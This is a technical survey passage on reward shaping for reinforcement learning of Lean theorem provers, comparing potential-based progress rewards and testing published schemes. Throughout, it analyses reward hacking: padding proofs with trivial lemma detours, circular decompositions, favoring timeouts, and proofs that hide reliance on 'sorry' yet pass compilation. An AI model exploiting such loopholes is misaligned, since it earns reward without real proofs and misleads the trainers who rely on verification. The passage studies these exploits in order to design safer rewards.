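The clearest attempt to predict progress in Lean is *LeanProgress*, by George, Huang and colleagues (2025). They used ReProver, an existing model that proposes tactics, to search for proofs of theorems from Lean Workbook Plus and from Mathlib4, Lean's main mathematics library, and found about 80,000 proofs. When the search found several proofs of a theorem, they kept the shortest, and they labelled each state in it with the number of steps left. Most of the proofs were very short, 2.47 steps on average, so they kept only 1% of those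 with up to five steps and larger shares of the longer ones, which raised the average to 10.1. They then trained DeepSeek Coder, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the number of steps left.

On 8,820 states from theorems it had not seen, the model gave exactly the right number 75.8% of the time when it could also read the tactics used so far, and 62.5% of the time from the tactic state alone. The average error was 3.15 steps with the tactics and 5.08 without them.

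The average error counts correct predictions as zero, so the 24% of predictions that are wrong miss by about 13 steps on average. With these predictions as the potential, a correct tactic should earn +1. If the prediction for the next state is 13 steps too high, the tactic earns −12, and the following tactic earns +14 once the prediction is right again. The errors cancel in the total, as the theorem implies, but a method that gives credit to individual tactics gets mostly noise at such points. The more accurate version also needs the earlier tactics, so its potential depends on the text of the proof and not on the open goals alone.

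The training data also contain no unprovable states, because every labelled state comes from a successful proof. If a tactic makes the goal unprovable, the model still predicts an ordinary number of steps, so the potential may give no warning when one would be most useful.

George and colleagues used the predictions to guide search. ReProver normally chooses which state to work on next by the probability its model gives to the tactics leading there. Adding the predicted steps to this score with a weight of 0.2 raised the share of Mathlib4 test theorems proved from 41.4% to 45.2%. A weight of 0.5 gave 44.5%, and using the predicted steps alone gave 18.5%, so the predictions work poorly as a replacement for the tactic model's score. Replacing DeepSeek Coder with Qwen 2.5 Coder raised prediction accuracy to 79.4% and the share of theorems proved to 46.4%, which suggests that better estimates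 of progress help search.

They propose using the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning, but only as future work, and they do not say whether the reward would be the prediction itself or its change. The experiments support the claim that a model can roughly estimate the ideal potential, but do not test whether a prover learns faster from it.

*HunyuanProver* (2024) similarly uses a critic that estimates the number of remaining steps by narrowing down a range, first roughly and then exactly. The training data caps this number at 64. Used as a potential, the estimate would be the same for all states at least 64 steps from the end, so a prover working on a very long proof would earn nothing for progress until it came within 64 steps of the end. The system also has a separate critic for whether the statement can be proved from a given state, which a count of steps doesn't show.

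### When the critic keeps learning

All of this assumes that Φ stays fixed, but a critic usually improves during training, often on the prover's own attempts.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the trainer reuses, on leaving a state, the score that the state had on arrival. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

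where t is the time at which the learner arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀, t₀).

For example, an attempt with γ = 1 might start in a state scored 0.3 and reach a second state scored 0.4. An update then raises the second state's score to 0.6. The prover moves on to a third state, scored 0.7, and the attempt ends with the potential at zero. If the trainer uses the stored 0.4, the rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to −0.3, minus the starting score. If it looks up the second state's score again and gets 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.7, which add up to −0.5. The 0.2 difference affects only attempts that were in the second state when the update happened, so the shaping no longer shifts every attempt by the same amount.

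The potential never has to stop changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Every time the learner entered a square, the program drew a new random potential for that square between 0 and 50. In another version, the potential was random between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tends to push the learner away from the goal. All the learners found the 41-step route, which contradicted the accepted opinion that a reward must stop changing before a learner can converge. This confirms the theorem, but the learners with random potentials took longer, and the theorem guarantees little about speed.

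If the potential changes during training, shaping is also no longer equivalent to starting with different value estimates. This is an argument for learned potentials, because starting estimates can't include information that arrives later, while a potential taken from a critic continues to influence which tactics the prover tries as the critic improves.

Bahrpeyma accepts the 2012 result but limits what it covers. The result holds without difficulty if the potential changes on a schedule fixed in advance. It can also hold if the potential depends on something that belongs in an expanded state, such as a count of past visits. But if the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or its current policy, Bahrpeyma argues, invariance in the original task "does not follow and should not be claimed". The guarantee then applies to a much larger problem, whose states include the learner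 itself.

This objection applies to a critic that learns from the prover's attempts. If the trainer freezes the critic while it collects a batch of attempts, the potential is the same for every attempt in the batch, and the original theorem covers comparisons between them. The objection still applies to claims about the whole course of training, because the prover's early attempts help determine its later rewards. The prover also has to adapt to rewards that change between batches, and neither theorem describes how well it does so.

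Rewards for stored attempts need separate care because the critic changes during training. Suppose a trainer saved a tactic that led from a state scored 0.4 to one scored 0.7, and the critic now scores these states 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the original reward is 0.3. Recomputing both scores gives 0.2, which is also legitimate because it is ordinary shaping with the current critic. Updating only the second score gives 0.4, which does not come from any potential. Bahrpeyma adds that recomputing both scores at every update gives the learner a series of different shaped problems instead of one, so convergence is a separate question.

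If a learned critic that scores states from 0 to 1 is used as the potential, it will naturally give a finished proof 1, but the rule for endings requires 0. Bahrpeyma notes that training does not produce the right value by itself, so the trainer has to set it. The guarantee also covers only rewards that the trainer adds to the final reward. It does not apply if the critic's score replaces the kernel's proof check, because the original objective is then gone.

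### The candidates compared

The theorem does not determine which potential is useful. Bahrpeyma reports a partial answer from Laud and DeJong (2003), who explain the benefit of shaping by the number of decisions between an action and a reward that is informative about it. By this measure, a potential that counts the tactics still needed is ideal, because each tactic immediately receives an informative reward. A potential that counts goals delays the credit for *constructor* until the prover closes the goals that tactic creates. The table compares these properties with what a trainer can compute.

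| Potential | What the trainer must observe | Computable? | How it can misguide the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| −(open goals) | The tactic state after each tactic | Yes, exactly | Splitting a goal earns a loss; closing easy goals earns as much as closing hard ones |
| Listed subgoals proved so far | A list fixed before the attempt, and which items the prover has established | Yes, once someone has written the list | A better route that avoids the list earns nothing on the way |
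| −(tactics still needed) | The shortest remaining proof | Only for very small theorems | With γ below 1, detours far from the end can earn positive rewards |
| −(predicted tactics still needed), as in George and colleagues' work | The tactic state, and for better accuracy the earlier tactics | Yes, with a trained model | Occasional large errors swamp the reward for a single step; dead ends can look provable |
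| −(errors in the draft) | Lean's messages on every draft, including the first | Yes, after each compilation | One error can hide others; *sorry* lowers the count unless the trainer counts it too |
| Critic's score from 0 to 1 | The state, and the score it had on arrival | Yes, with a trained model | High scores for unpromising states attract the prover until experience corrects them |

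## A worked attempt: Lean's verdicts on each tactic as a potential

The approaches compared above all assign a number to each state and derive the reward from it. Kim and Yun instead reward each tactic according to Lean's verdict on it, then argue in an appendix that these rewards amount to differences of a potential. They also trained two provers with the rewards, so their work provides numbers for checking the theorem's conditions and some evidence on whether the rewards help.

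### From verdicts to scores

The model writes a whole proof, and Lean reports which tactics contain errors. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the first error and everything after it score −0.1. Kim and Yun penalize the later tactics because they build on an invalid beginning. But if the error lies in one branch of a case analysis, even a correct proof of the next branch scores −0.1.

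Suppose the model swaps the last two tactics in the proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p and applies *exact h.1*, which proves p, to the goal q. Lean reports an error at the third tactic, so the four tactics score −0.05, −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1. The correct proof opens with the same two tactics, and all four of its tactics score 1.

Kim and Yun train with GRPO, using groups of four proofs per theorem. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a proof gets the same outcome term, which is the proof's final reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The first token of each tactic also gets a tactic term, which is the tactic's score minus the group's average final reward. They choose the first token because it usually names the tactic, such as *intro* or *have*, and so determines the kind of step.

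If one proof in a group of four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The outcome term in the successful proof is 1.5, and the first token of each tactic gets another 0.75, for a total of 2.25. In a failed proof the outcome term is −0.5, and the total for each tactic's first token is −0.8 before the error and −0.85 from the error on. The location of the error therefore changes a first token's credit by only 0.05, compared with a difference of about 3 between successful and failed proofs.

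The scores matter more when all four proofs fail, because the outcome term is then zero but the tactic term is still −0.05 or −0.1. Training then discourages every tactic the model tried, but those before the first error only half as much.

### What training with the scores achieved

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on a random sample of 10,000 training problems. They tested both models on miniF2F and ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and counted a theorem as proved if any of 32 or 64 attempts succeeded. The table shows the percentage of theorems STP-Lean proved with 64 attempts, with standard deviations.

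| Training of STP-Lean | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| Final reward only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| Final reward and tactic scores | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Return-based: each tactic also gets credit for later rewards | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

On miniF2F, the combined reward beats the final reward alone by 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 theorems in the test set. This gain is only slightly larger than the margins. On ProofNet, no form of reinforcement learning beat the model that Kim and Yun started from.

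Two models, two benchmarks and two numbers of attempts give eight comparisons between the combined reward and the final reward alone. The combined reward is ahead in seven and level in one. In only two of the seven do the one-standard-deviation ranges not overlap. These are the 1.3-point gain above and STP-Lean's 18.6 ± 0.3 against 17.4 ± 0.6 on ProofNet with 32 attempts. The other five differences are within noise. On miniF2F, for example, STP-Lean scored 57.1 ± 0.8 against 55.7 ± 1 with 32 attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover scored 57.8 ± 0.4 against 57.4 ± 0.4 with 64.

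Nearly all the leads point the same way, which is still some evidence, but the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same models and problems. If the margins come from testing one trained model repeatedly, they also leave out the variation between training runs.

These provers were not strong even when Kim and Yun trained them. *StepFun-Prover Preview* (Shang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reported 70.0% on miniF2F with one attempt per theorem, using a model that revises its proofs in response to Lean's messages. The tactic scores add the most when every proof in a group fails. That would happen less often with a stronger prover, so the gain might not carry over.

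### The potential the scores stand for

The ideal potential in Kim and Yun's appendix is the probability that the prover will complete the proof written so far. They assume that a proof fails only by containing an error and that no later tactic can repair one. The probability is then the product of the chances that each remaining tactic is valid. If a proof needs five tactics and each is valid with probability 0.9, the potential starts at 0.9⁵, or 0.59. It rises to 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 with each valid tactic. At the first error it drops to zero and stays there.

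The table compares the change in this potential (γ = 1) to the scores Kim and Yun use. The failed proof has its first error at the third tactic.

| Tactic | Successful proof: change in potential | Successful proof: score | Failed proof: change in potential | Failed proof: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.07 | 1 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| 2 | +0.07 | 1 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +0.08 | 1 | −0.73 | −0.1 |
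| 4 | +0.09 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | +0.10 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Kim and Yun justify the scores by their order: tactics in successful proofs rank highest, then valid tactics in failed proofs, then errors and the tactics after them. The potential's values have the same order, but potential-based shaping rewards the change in the potential, and those changes don't match the scores. A valid tactic raises the ideal potential by the same small amount whether or not the proof later fails, but it scores 1 if the proof succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. After an error, the potential cannot fall any further, but each later tactic still scores −0.1.

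The ideal potential also gives a finished proof a value of 1 instead of the required 0. With γ = 1 this is harmless, because the leftover term is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, which only doubles the final reward.

### One potential per attempt

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Kim and Yun do not train with the ideal potential. They argue instead that the scores themselves imply a potential. Take one finished attempt, with γ = 1, and set the potential of its last state to zero. Then work backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the difference across each tactic equals its score. For the two attempts in the table above, this gives:

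| Point in the attempt | Φ from the successful proof | Φ from the failed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −5 | 0.4 |
| After tactic 1 | −4 | 0.35 |
| After tactic 2 | −3 | 0.3 |
| After tactic 3 | −2 | 0.2 |
| After tactic 4 | −1 | 0.1 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

The differences match the scores in both columns. But both attempts begin in the same state, the bare theorem, which has a potential of −5 in one attempt and 0.4 in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping shifts the return of every attempt from a given start by the same amount, −Φ(start). The scores instead add 5 to the return of the successful attempt and subtract 0.4 from that of the failed one.

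Allowing the last state to have a different potential does not solve the problem. Both attempts to prove p ∧ q → q ∧ p begin with *intro h*, which leads from the same starting state to the same next state. This tactic scores 1 in the attempt that works and −0.05 in the one that goes wrong two tactics later. No potential on states can produce both scores, because Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) is the same in both attempts. A more detailed state would not help, because Kim and Yun's state is already the whole text of the proof so far, and that text is the same each time.

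The backwards construction works for any rewards, because if you take the running totals of any list of numbers, the differences between consecutive totals are the original numbers. It works even for the padding trick, where a prover earned 0.5 for each of ten trivial claims, and gives the start a potential of −5. So finding a potential for each attempt separately doesn't show whether a reward is safe. The theorem needs one potential that holds for all attempts.

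*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation, that any reward is already a potential difference at every step except the last. It points out that a potential built this way usually depends on the learner's actions, so the guarantee does not follow. The simplest form of its correction takes back every bonus before the attempt ends, by replacing the last bonus with minus the sum of the earlier ones. The proof that this is safe assumes that the bonus for a step never depends on later actions, a condition the paper calls "future-agnostic".

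Applying the correction to Kim and Yun's scores, which fail this condition, shows why the condition is needed. The five tactics of the successful proof would earn 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and those of the failed proof −0.05, −0.05, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, so each proof's rewards sum to zero. But after two tactics, the rewards still to come total −2 on the successful route (−1 with the final reward included) and 0.1 on the failed one. A learner that considers only those remaining rewards would learn to fail. If the scores for the first two tactics did not depend on what came later, the correction for them would be the same on both routes and the comparison would be fair.

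The potentials of Okudo and Yamada and of Devlin and Kudenko also depend on more than the current state, but their values are known when the prover reaches that state. Bahrpeyma says the theorem on changing potentials does not cover potentials reconstructed from later information.

*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes LeanListener, which scores each tactic from Lean's immediate response rather than in hindsight. An invalid tactic gets a negative reward and an applicable one a positive reward, with a further amount based on how many goals remain. The same tactic in the same state always earns the same reward, so the contradiction above does not arise. But the rewards are still not a potential difference, because a prover that collects a fixed bonus for every applicable tactic can gain by cycling through the same states.

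Kim and Yun do not rely on the theorem to justify their method. They write that they "do not claim any formal optimality guarantee" for the shaped reward in their setting, and they describe the potential as a conceptual framework for designing and interpreting the scores. Their wording is less careful in the main text, where they call the method a discrete approximation of potential-based shaping. A reader could easily take that to mean that the shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

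### Why the scores do little harm

Kim and Yun's main method gives each tactic credit only for its own score, which makes the scores safer than the failed proof suggests. A valid tactic scores 1 if the prover goes on to finish the proof and −0.05 if it doesn't, while a tactic with an error always scores −0.1. Suppose tactics A and B are both valid, and the prover finishes the proof 60% of the time after A and 40% of the time after B. A's average score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.58, and B's is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.37. The average scores therefore rank tactics by their chance of success, as the final reward does, except that they also rank valid tactics that never lead to a proof above tactics with errors.

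Timeouts are an exception, because Kim and Yun give an attempt no tactic rewards, positive or negative, if Lean cannot check it within 15 seconds. A tactic that always leads to a timeout averages 0, while a valid one that leads to a proof 4% of the time averages −0.008. Training on the tactic scores alone would therefore favor the timeout.

The ranking can be wrong if the trainer adds up the scores, because longer proofs then earn more. Suppose one prover succeeds in 30% of its attempts and always writes five tactics, and another succeeds in 20% and always writes fifteen. When either fails, the first error is at the third tactic. Including the final reward, the better prover averages 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 1.52, while the worse one averages a higher 0.2 × 16 − 0.8 × 1.4 = 2.08.

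Kim and Yun's return-based variant comes closest to adding up the scores, and it reached 57.5% on miniF2F, against 59.2% for the main method. They attribute the gap to unstable training, since returns need a learned value estimate to control their scale and variance. The result is therefore not clear evidence of the distortion. In the variants that did not use returns, average proof length stayed stable during training, so the models do not seem to have learned to pad their proofs.

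If the scores mostly repeat the final reward at the first token of each tactic, Lean's separate verdicts may contribute little. Kim and Yun tested this by giving every tactic in a failed proof −0.1, so the score no longer depended on where the error was. STP-Lean proved 58.7 ± 0.8% of miniF2F with 64 attempts, within noise of the 59.2% with separate penalties. On ProofNet the proof rate fell from 19.0 ± 0.3% to 18.1 ± 0.6%, and they conclude that separate penalties matter. Removing the first-error rule, so that only tactics with errors of their own got the larger penalty, gave 58.2 ± 0.7% on miniF2F.

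The placement of the credit made at least as much difference. Spreading the tactic term over all the tokens of a tactic gave 57.8 ± 0.7 on miniF2F, and putting it on the last token gave 57.5 ± 0.6. Neither beat the 57.9 ± 0.5 from the final reward alone. The experiments thus support adding credit at the point where the model chooses a tactic, but they don't test potential-based shaping, because no variant used a potential defined on states.

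### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun also describe a failure that different penalties would not fix. It occurred on a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for every a and b. Their model wrote out the equation for nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called *omega*, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, which failed because it cannot reason about an unknown function. Lean had accepted the fourteen tactics before *omega*. Each gets −0.05, the same as a tactic in a sound opening of a failed proof, although together they brought the proof no closer.

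The ideal potential in the appendix has the same weakness. It assumes that only an error can stop a proof, so it rises after every valid tactic. The prover's actual chance of finishing would hardly change after a pointless substitution, and it would fall if the substitution led the prover towards a dead end. The actual chance is therefore a better potential than the formula Kim and Yun use to represent it.

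### Estimating the chance of completion

A trainer can estimate this chance by having a model finish the proof several times from a given point and counting the successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes this approach for language models' step-by-step reasoning, where each step's reward is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends the same difference as a reward, because using a strong model's chance of success itself as the reward can overvalue trivial steps.

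*SHAPE* (2026) also uses a potential estimated at each point, but it discounts longer steps more heavily. A long step that leaves an estimate of 0.9 unchanged loses 0.045 if its discount factor is 0.95. This discounting gives up exact invariance to discourage long-winded reasoning.

The plain difference is a real potential difference as long as the model that finishes the proofs stays fixed, because the estimate depends on the proof state reached, not on the outcome of one attempt. But ten completions from each of the five unfinished states in a five-tactic proof require fifty more proofs and fifty more Lean checks. Even then, if the true chance is 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, twice the gain of 0.07 from one good tactic in the example above. Kim and Yun's scores use only messages that Lean already produces when it checks the proof, so they add almost no compute to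 training.

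## The case that the progress rewards now in use are not potentials

The tactic scores that Kim and Yun used do not come from any single potential. On the second of the three views, this is typical. Progress rewards could be potential-based, but most of those researchers train with are not. We can check whether a reward comes from a potential by adding up what a prover earns along a few well-chosen routes, without searching through possible potentials.

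### Two tests

With γ = 1, potential-based shaping rewards over any part of an attempt add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), whatever happens in between. This gives two tests for any progress reward.

If progress rewards come from a potential, they must total zero whenever the prover leaves a state and returns to it (the loop test). They must also total the same on any two routes between the same two states (the two-routes test). A single failure of either test shows that no potential produces the reward.

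The two-routes test also works in reverse. If every route from the start to a given state earns the same total, that total depends only on the state, and the reward for each tactic is the change in that total. Jenner and colleagues prove both directions and compare the result to gravity, where the energy needed for a climb depends only on where it starts and ends.

All endings count as one state here, because the rule for endings sets their potential to zero. Two complete attempts at the same theorem therefore start and end in the same states, so they must earn the same total progress reward even if one succeeds and the other fails. This version of the test is the useful one for whole-proof systems. It also suits Kim and Yun's setting, where the state is a text that only grows. An attempt there never returns to an earlier state, so the loop test does not apply.

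With γ below 1, the two routes must also have the same number of tactics, because discounting alone changes the total for a longer route. Even a potential-based reward can then have a non-zero total on a loop. If Φ is 2 at the loop's starting state and γ is 0.9, a loop of two tactics adds 0.81 × 2 − 2 = −0.38.

### Credit that never falls below zero

In Leanabell-Prover-V2, Ji and colleagues tried giving each tactic a subgoal credit of max(0, 1 − goals after/goals before). The table shows a detour in which the prover claims something trivial, proves it and then removes it from the hypotheses with the tactic *clear*. Without *clear*, the claim would stay among the hypotheses, so the tactic state would differ slightly from the original.

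| Tactic | Open goals afterwards | Ji and colleagues' credit | Same ratio, negative values allowed | Change in −(open goals) | Change in −ln(1 + open goals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *have t : True* | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.41 |
| *trivial* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.41 |
| *clear t* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The prover is back where it started and has earned 0.5, so the credit fails the loop test. Allowing negative values does not fix this, because the detour then earns −0.5, which would discourage useful side claims as much as pointless ones. The rewards do not cancel because the formula gives different sizes to doubling the goal count from one to two and halving it on the way back. A designer who wants to reward proportional changes can use a logarithm, as in the last column, and get a true potential that is zero when no goals remain.

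The credit also fails the two-routes test. After *intro h* in the proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p, the prover can finish with *constructor*, *exact h.2* and *exact h.1*, which earn 0, 0.5 and 1. It can also name the two halves of h with *have hq := h.2* and *have hp := h.1*, then finish with *exact ⟨hq, hp⟩*. These tactics earn 0, 0 and 1, because a *have* that comes with its proof opens no new goal. Both routes take three tactics and end with no goals, so discounting cannot explain why the first earns 1.5 and the second earns 1.

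How much a prover could gain depends on how the trainer combines the credits for a whole proof. The paper defines the subgoal credit for a single tactic but gives no rule for combining the credits, although it explicitly defines another term, for powerful tactics, as an average over the proof.

If the trainer sums the credits, each detour adds 0.5, and only the length limit stops the prover from adding more. If the trainer averages them, detours help much less. A ten-tactic proof with one goal open throughout earns 1 for its last tactic, an average of 0.1. One detour, without the *clear*, raises the average to 1.5/12, or 0.125, and ten detours raise it to 0.2. More detours can't raise it above 0.25, the average over a detour's two tactics. In the four-tactic proof above, where the average is already 0.375, a detour lowers it. Under both rules, two finished proofs of the same theorem can earn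 different amounts, so the credit isn't a potential difference.

Ji and colleagues tried three such terms, each applied only when the proof was finished. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover and tested each variant on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1% |
| Reward for success or failure only | 68.4% |
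| With a term for the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| With a term for powerful tactics such as *ring* and *simp* | 68.0% |
| With subgoal credit | 67.2% |

The model trained with subgoal credit solved three fewer problems than the one trained with the plain reward, and the model trained with the tactic-count term solved two more. These differences could easily come from chance. The plain reward alone gave almost all of the improvement over the starting model.

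Ji and colleagues describe shorter proofs as better, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics with a positive weight, which would favor longer ones. A minus sign may be missing. The tactic-count term fails the loop test with either sign, because any detour of two tactics adds two to the count.

### Rewards for lemmas

The simplest lemma reward is a fixed bonus for each lemma proved. It fails the loop test because the prover can prove a lemma, collect the bonus and discard the lemma. Rewarding decomposition goes back at least to *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically* (Dong, Mahankali and Ma, 2024), and several later provers reward lemmas less directly.

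*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), often a reference point for this approach, mainly uses the usual final reward, which doesn't depend on lemmas. The model first reasons about how to break the theorem into lemmas and then writes the proof. Because the proofs often departed from the plan, Ren and colleagues added a "consistency reward" early in training that penalizes a proof for leaving out any of the planned lemmas. They don't give its formula. A correct proof with all the planned lemmas can earn a different total from a correct proof without them, so the reward fails the two-routes test. But extra lemmas earn nothing, so the model has no reason to pad a proof with them. If anything, the incentive is to plan fewer lemmas, since a plan with none leaves nothing to omit. Ren and colleagues report that enforcing the plan made proofs more accurate, especially on complex theorems.

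*Seed-Prover* (2025) combines the final reward with a formatting penalty that encourages the model to write lemmas before attempting the main theorem. Here too, one successful proof can receive a lower reward than another.

Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), gives the prover no reward for lemmas. The prover gets 1 for a verified proof and −1 for anything else. A separate model writes a sketch, meaning a proof of the theorem from lemmas that are still unproved. This model gets 1 if the sketch contains at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check, and receives a quality score of at least 0.7 from a language model acting as judge. Otherwise it gets −1. Adding a third lemma can therefore raise the sketch model's reward by 2, while adding a fourth does not raise it by itself. Trivial lemmas may not be an easy way to reach three, because the judge's score also depends on how finely the sketch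 divides the problem and whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. If the system's natural-language prover finds any of the lemmas false, it rejects the sketch.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, reward decomposition with a formula much like Ji and colleagues'. Their system proves in Lean that programs meet their specifications. It measures the difficulty of a statement by counting the logical and program operators in it, and it scores a set of lemmas by

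max(1 − difficulty of the lemmas/difficulty of the goal, 0)

where the difficulty of the lemmas is a smoothed version of the hardest lemma's count. In their example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. The score drops to zero unless Lean confirms that the lemmas together prove the goal, and unless a random search fails to find a counterexample to any of them. The model receives this score before anyone has proved the lemmas.

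Suppose the model replaces a goal G, which has 18 operators, with the single lemma G ∧ G, which has 37. This scores 0. It then replaces G ∧ G with G, which scores 1 − 18/37, or 0.51, so it has earned 0.51 by returning to the goal it started with. Both steps pass the checks, because each statement follows from the other and, if G is true, the search will find no counterexample.

The score also gives several small steps a higher total than one large step. Going from 18 operators to a lemma with 9 and then to one with 3 earns 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17, while going straight from 18 to 3 earns 0.83. These totals matter only if training adds up the scores. Li and colleagues score each decomposition separately, so the first step of the circle earns nothing and training does not encourage it.

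The shaping theorem covers only rewards added to a final reward, so it reveals little about Li and colleagues' system. They use reinforcement learning only for decomposition, with the score as the whole reward, and train the model to prove the lemmas by imitating successful proofs. The sketch model in *Seed-Prover 1.5* also has a score but no final reward. Such a score has to be justified by how well it predicts finished proofs. Li and colleagues' system proved 62.0% of 427 program-verification tasks, 2.6 times as many as the best system they compared it with. However, they describe the gain from reinforcement learning as modest compared with that from the earlier supervised training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score works as a training reward.

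Another way to value lemmas is to see whether they help. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) scores a plan by running a solver on it several times from scratch and recording how often it finds a proof, with a preference for shorter proofs. If every run fails, the plan scores 0. Ten trivial lemmas score no better than an empty plan unless they make the solver succeed more often. Apart from the preference for short proofs, this is the final reward itself, averaged over several tries, so there is no extra reward to test. The drawback is that every plan needs several proof searches.

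Rewards for reducing errors are rarer in formal proving. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), success or failure is the primary reward, and some researchers have explored error messages as an additional signal. Whether such a signal passes the loop test depends on how the reward changes when errors increase. If a prover earns 0.5 for each error it removes and loses nothing for each one it adds, it can add three errors, remove them and earn 1.5.

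### Keeping out worthless subgoals

A designer who rewards subgoals without the potential form has to decide which ones deserve it. The most careful rules of this kind are in the system of Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), *ImProver 2*, which trains a small model to rewrite proofs that are already correct. One of its aims is modularity, which it measures by the number of side claims in a proof. The system leaves out four kinds of side claim:

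- Claims that repeat an earlier goal. The system compares goals in a standard form, so renaming variables or reordering hypotheses does not make a claim new.
- Claims that merely restate the goal they come from, for example with an extra "for all" in front.
- Claims whose proofs take two steps or fewer, which removes most of what a single automatic tactic can prove.
- Claims that the rest of the proof doesn't use. The system starts with the claims that the main argument uses, adds the ones that those claims use, and continues until nothing changes. A long chain of lemmas that leads nowhere never counts.

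Ahuja and colleagues say the checks for repeated and restated goals are there to prevent reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended result. The trivial claim from the padding example fails the third and fourth rules.

But Ahuja and colleagues accept that their rules don't eliminate all debatable decompositions. One of the paper's examples is a theorem from logic, which says that one system of axioms proves no more than another. The rewritten proof makes two side claims, that the theorem holds if one set of axioms contains the other and that this containment holds. The last line applies the first claim to the second. Both claims count, because each takes a few tactics and the last line uses both. A prover could rework a great many proofs this way, by picking some true statement A on the way to B and proving "A implies B" and "A" separately. This sometimes makes a proof clearer,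 but it can also be padding.

Runaway padding did not happen in the experiments. The average gain rose from 0.003 to 0.143 counted claims per theorem over three rounds of training, or about one extra claim for every seven theorems. It fell to 0.096 in a fourth round.

The rule about use makes these filters hard to adapt to a prover in training, because nobody knows whether a proof will use a lemma until the proof is finished. If the trainer waits, the credit comes too late to help with unfinished attempts. If it gives the credit retroactively, the bonus depends on how the attempt ends, as Kim and Yun's scores do.

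A potential needs none of these rules, since its rewards cancel on every detour, including tricks nobody has thought of yet. But it also gives no net reward for a good lemma, which would defeat the purpose of *ImProver 2*, since *ImProver 2* aims to produce modular proofs.

### Does failing the tests matter?

If a reward fails the tests, the theorem no longer guarantees that it preserves the optimal policy. But the necessity result concerns environments constructed so that such a reward changes the optimal policy, so the reward may still do no harm in Lean.

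There is also a positive argument for a reward like Ji and colleagues' if every successful proof earns more than every failed attempt, bonus included. Lean is deterministic, so a prover that has learned a proof of a theorem can produce it every time. The best possible prover will therefore still prove every theorem within its reach, and the bonus will affect only which proof it gives. The padding scheme described at the beginning lacks this protection because it also rewards failed attempts.

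The argument weakens for real provers, which succeed only some of the time. Suppose each theorem needs one goal and no side claims, a failure earns 0, and a success earns 1 plus its subgoal credits. An ordinary success earns 2, because the last tactic brings a credit of 1, while a success padded with six detours earns 5. A prover that pads its proofs this way and succeeds 20% of the time then averages 1, which is more than the 0.6 averaged by a better prover that succeeds 30% of the time without padding.

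Capping the bonus limits how far the reward can favor a less successful prover. If a success earns 1 plus a bonus between 0 and B, the less successful of two provers can earn a higher average reward only when the other's success rate is less than (1 + B) times its own. With B = 0.1, a prover that succeeds 30% of the time cannot earn less on average than one that succeeds less than about 27% of the time.

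Training methods that compare answers within a group can also penalize correct proofs. Suppose two of four attempts fail and earn 0, one ordinary proof earns 2, and one proof with ten detours earns 7. The average is 2.25, so the ordinary proof scores below average and training makes the model less likely to write it again. This effect would not show up in the miniF2F scores for Ji and colleagues' subgoal credit, because a padded proof counts as solved like any other.

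The guarantee that failures earn nothing also depends on the check for success. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang examined every compiled proof for hidden dependence on *sorry*. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, they found proofs that compiled and passed a text search for *sorry* but still relied on it. With 128 attempts per problem, they discarded 8 such proofs from ordinary sampling and 19 from their tree search, though they do not attribute the difference to the search. Ren and colleagues had earlier traced the same model's behavior to a flaw in Lean 4.9.0, in which the tactic *apply?* sometimes failed to report that it had left a gap. If training relies on compilation alone, such proofs would earn the final reward and any bonus that comes with it.

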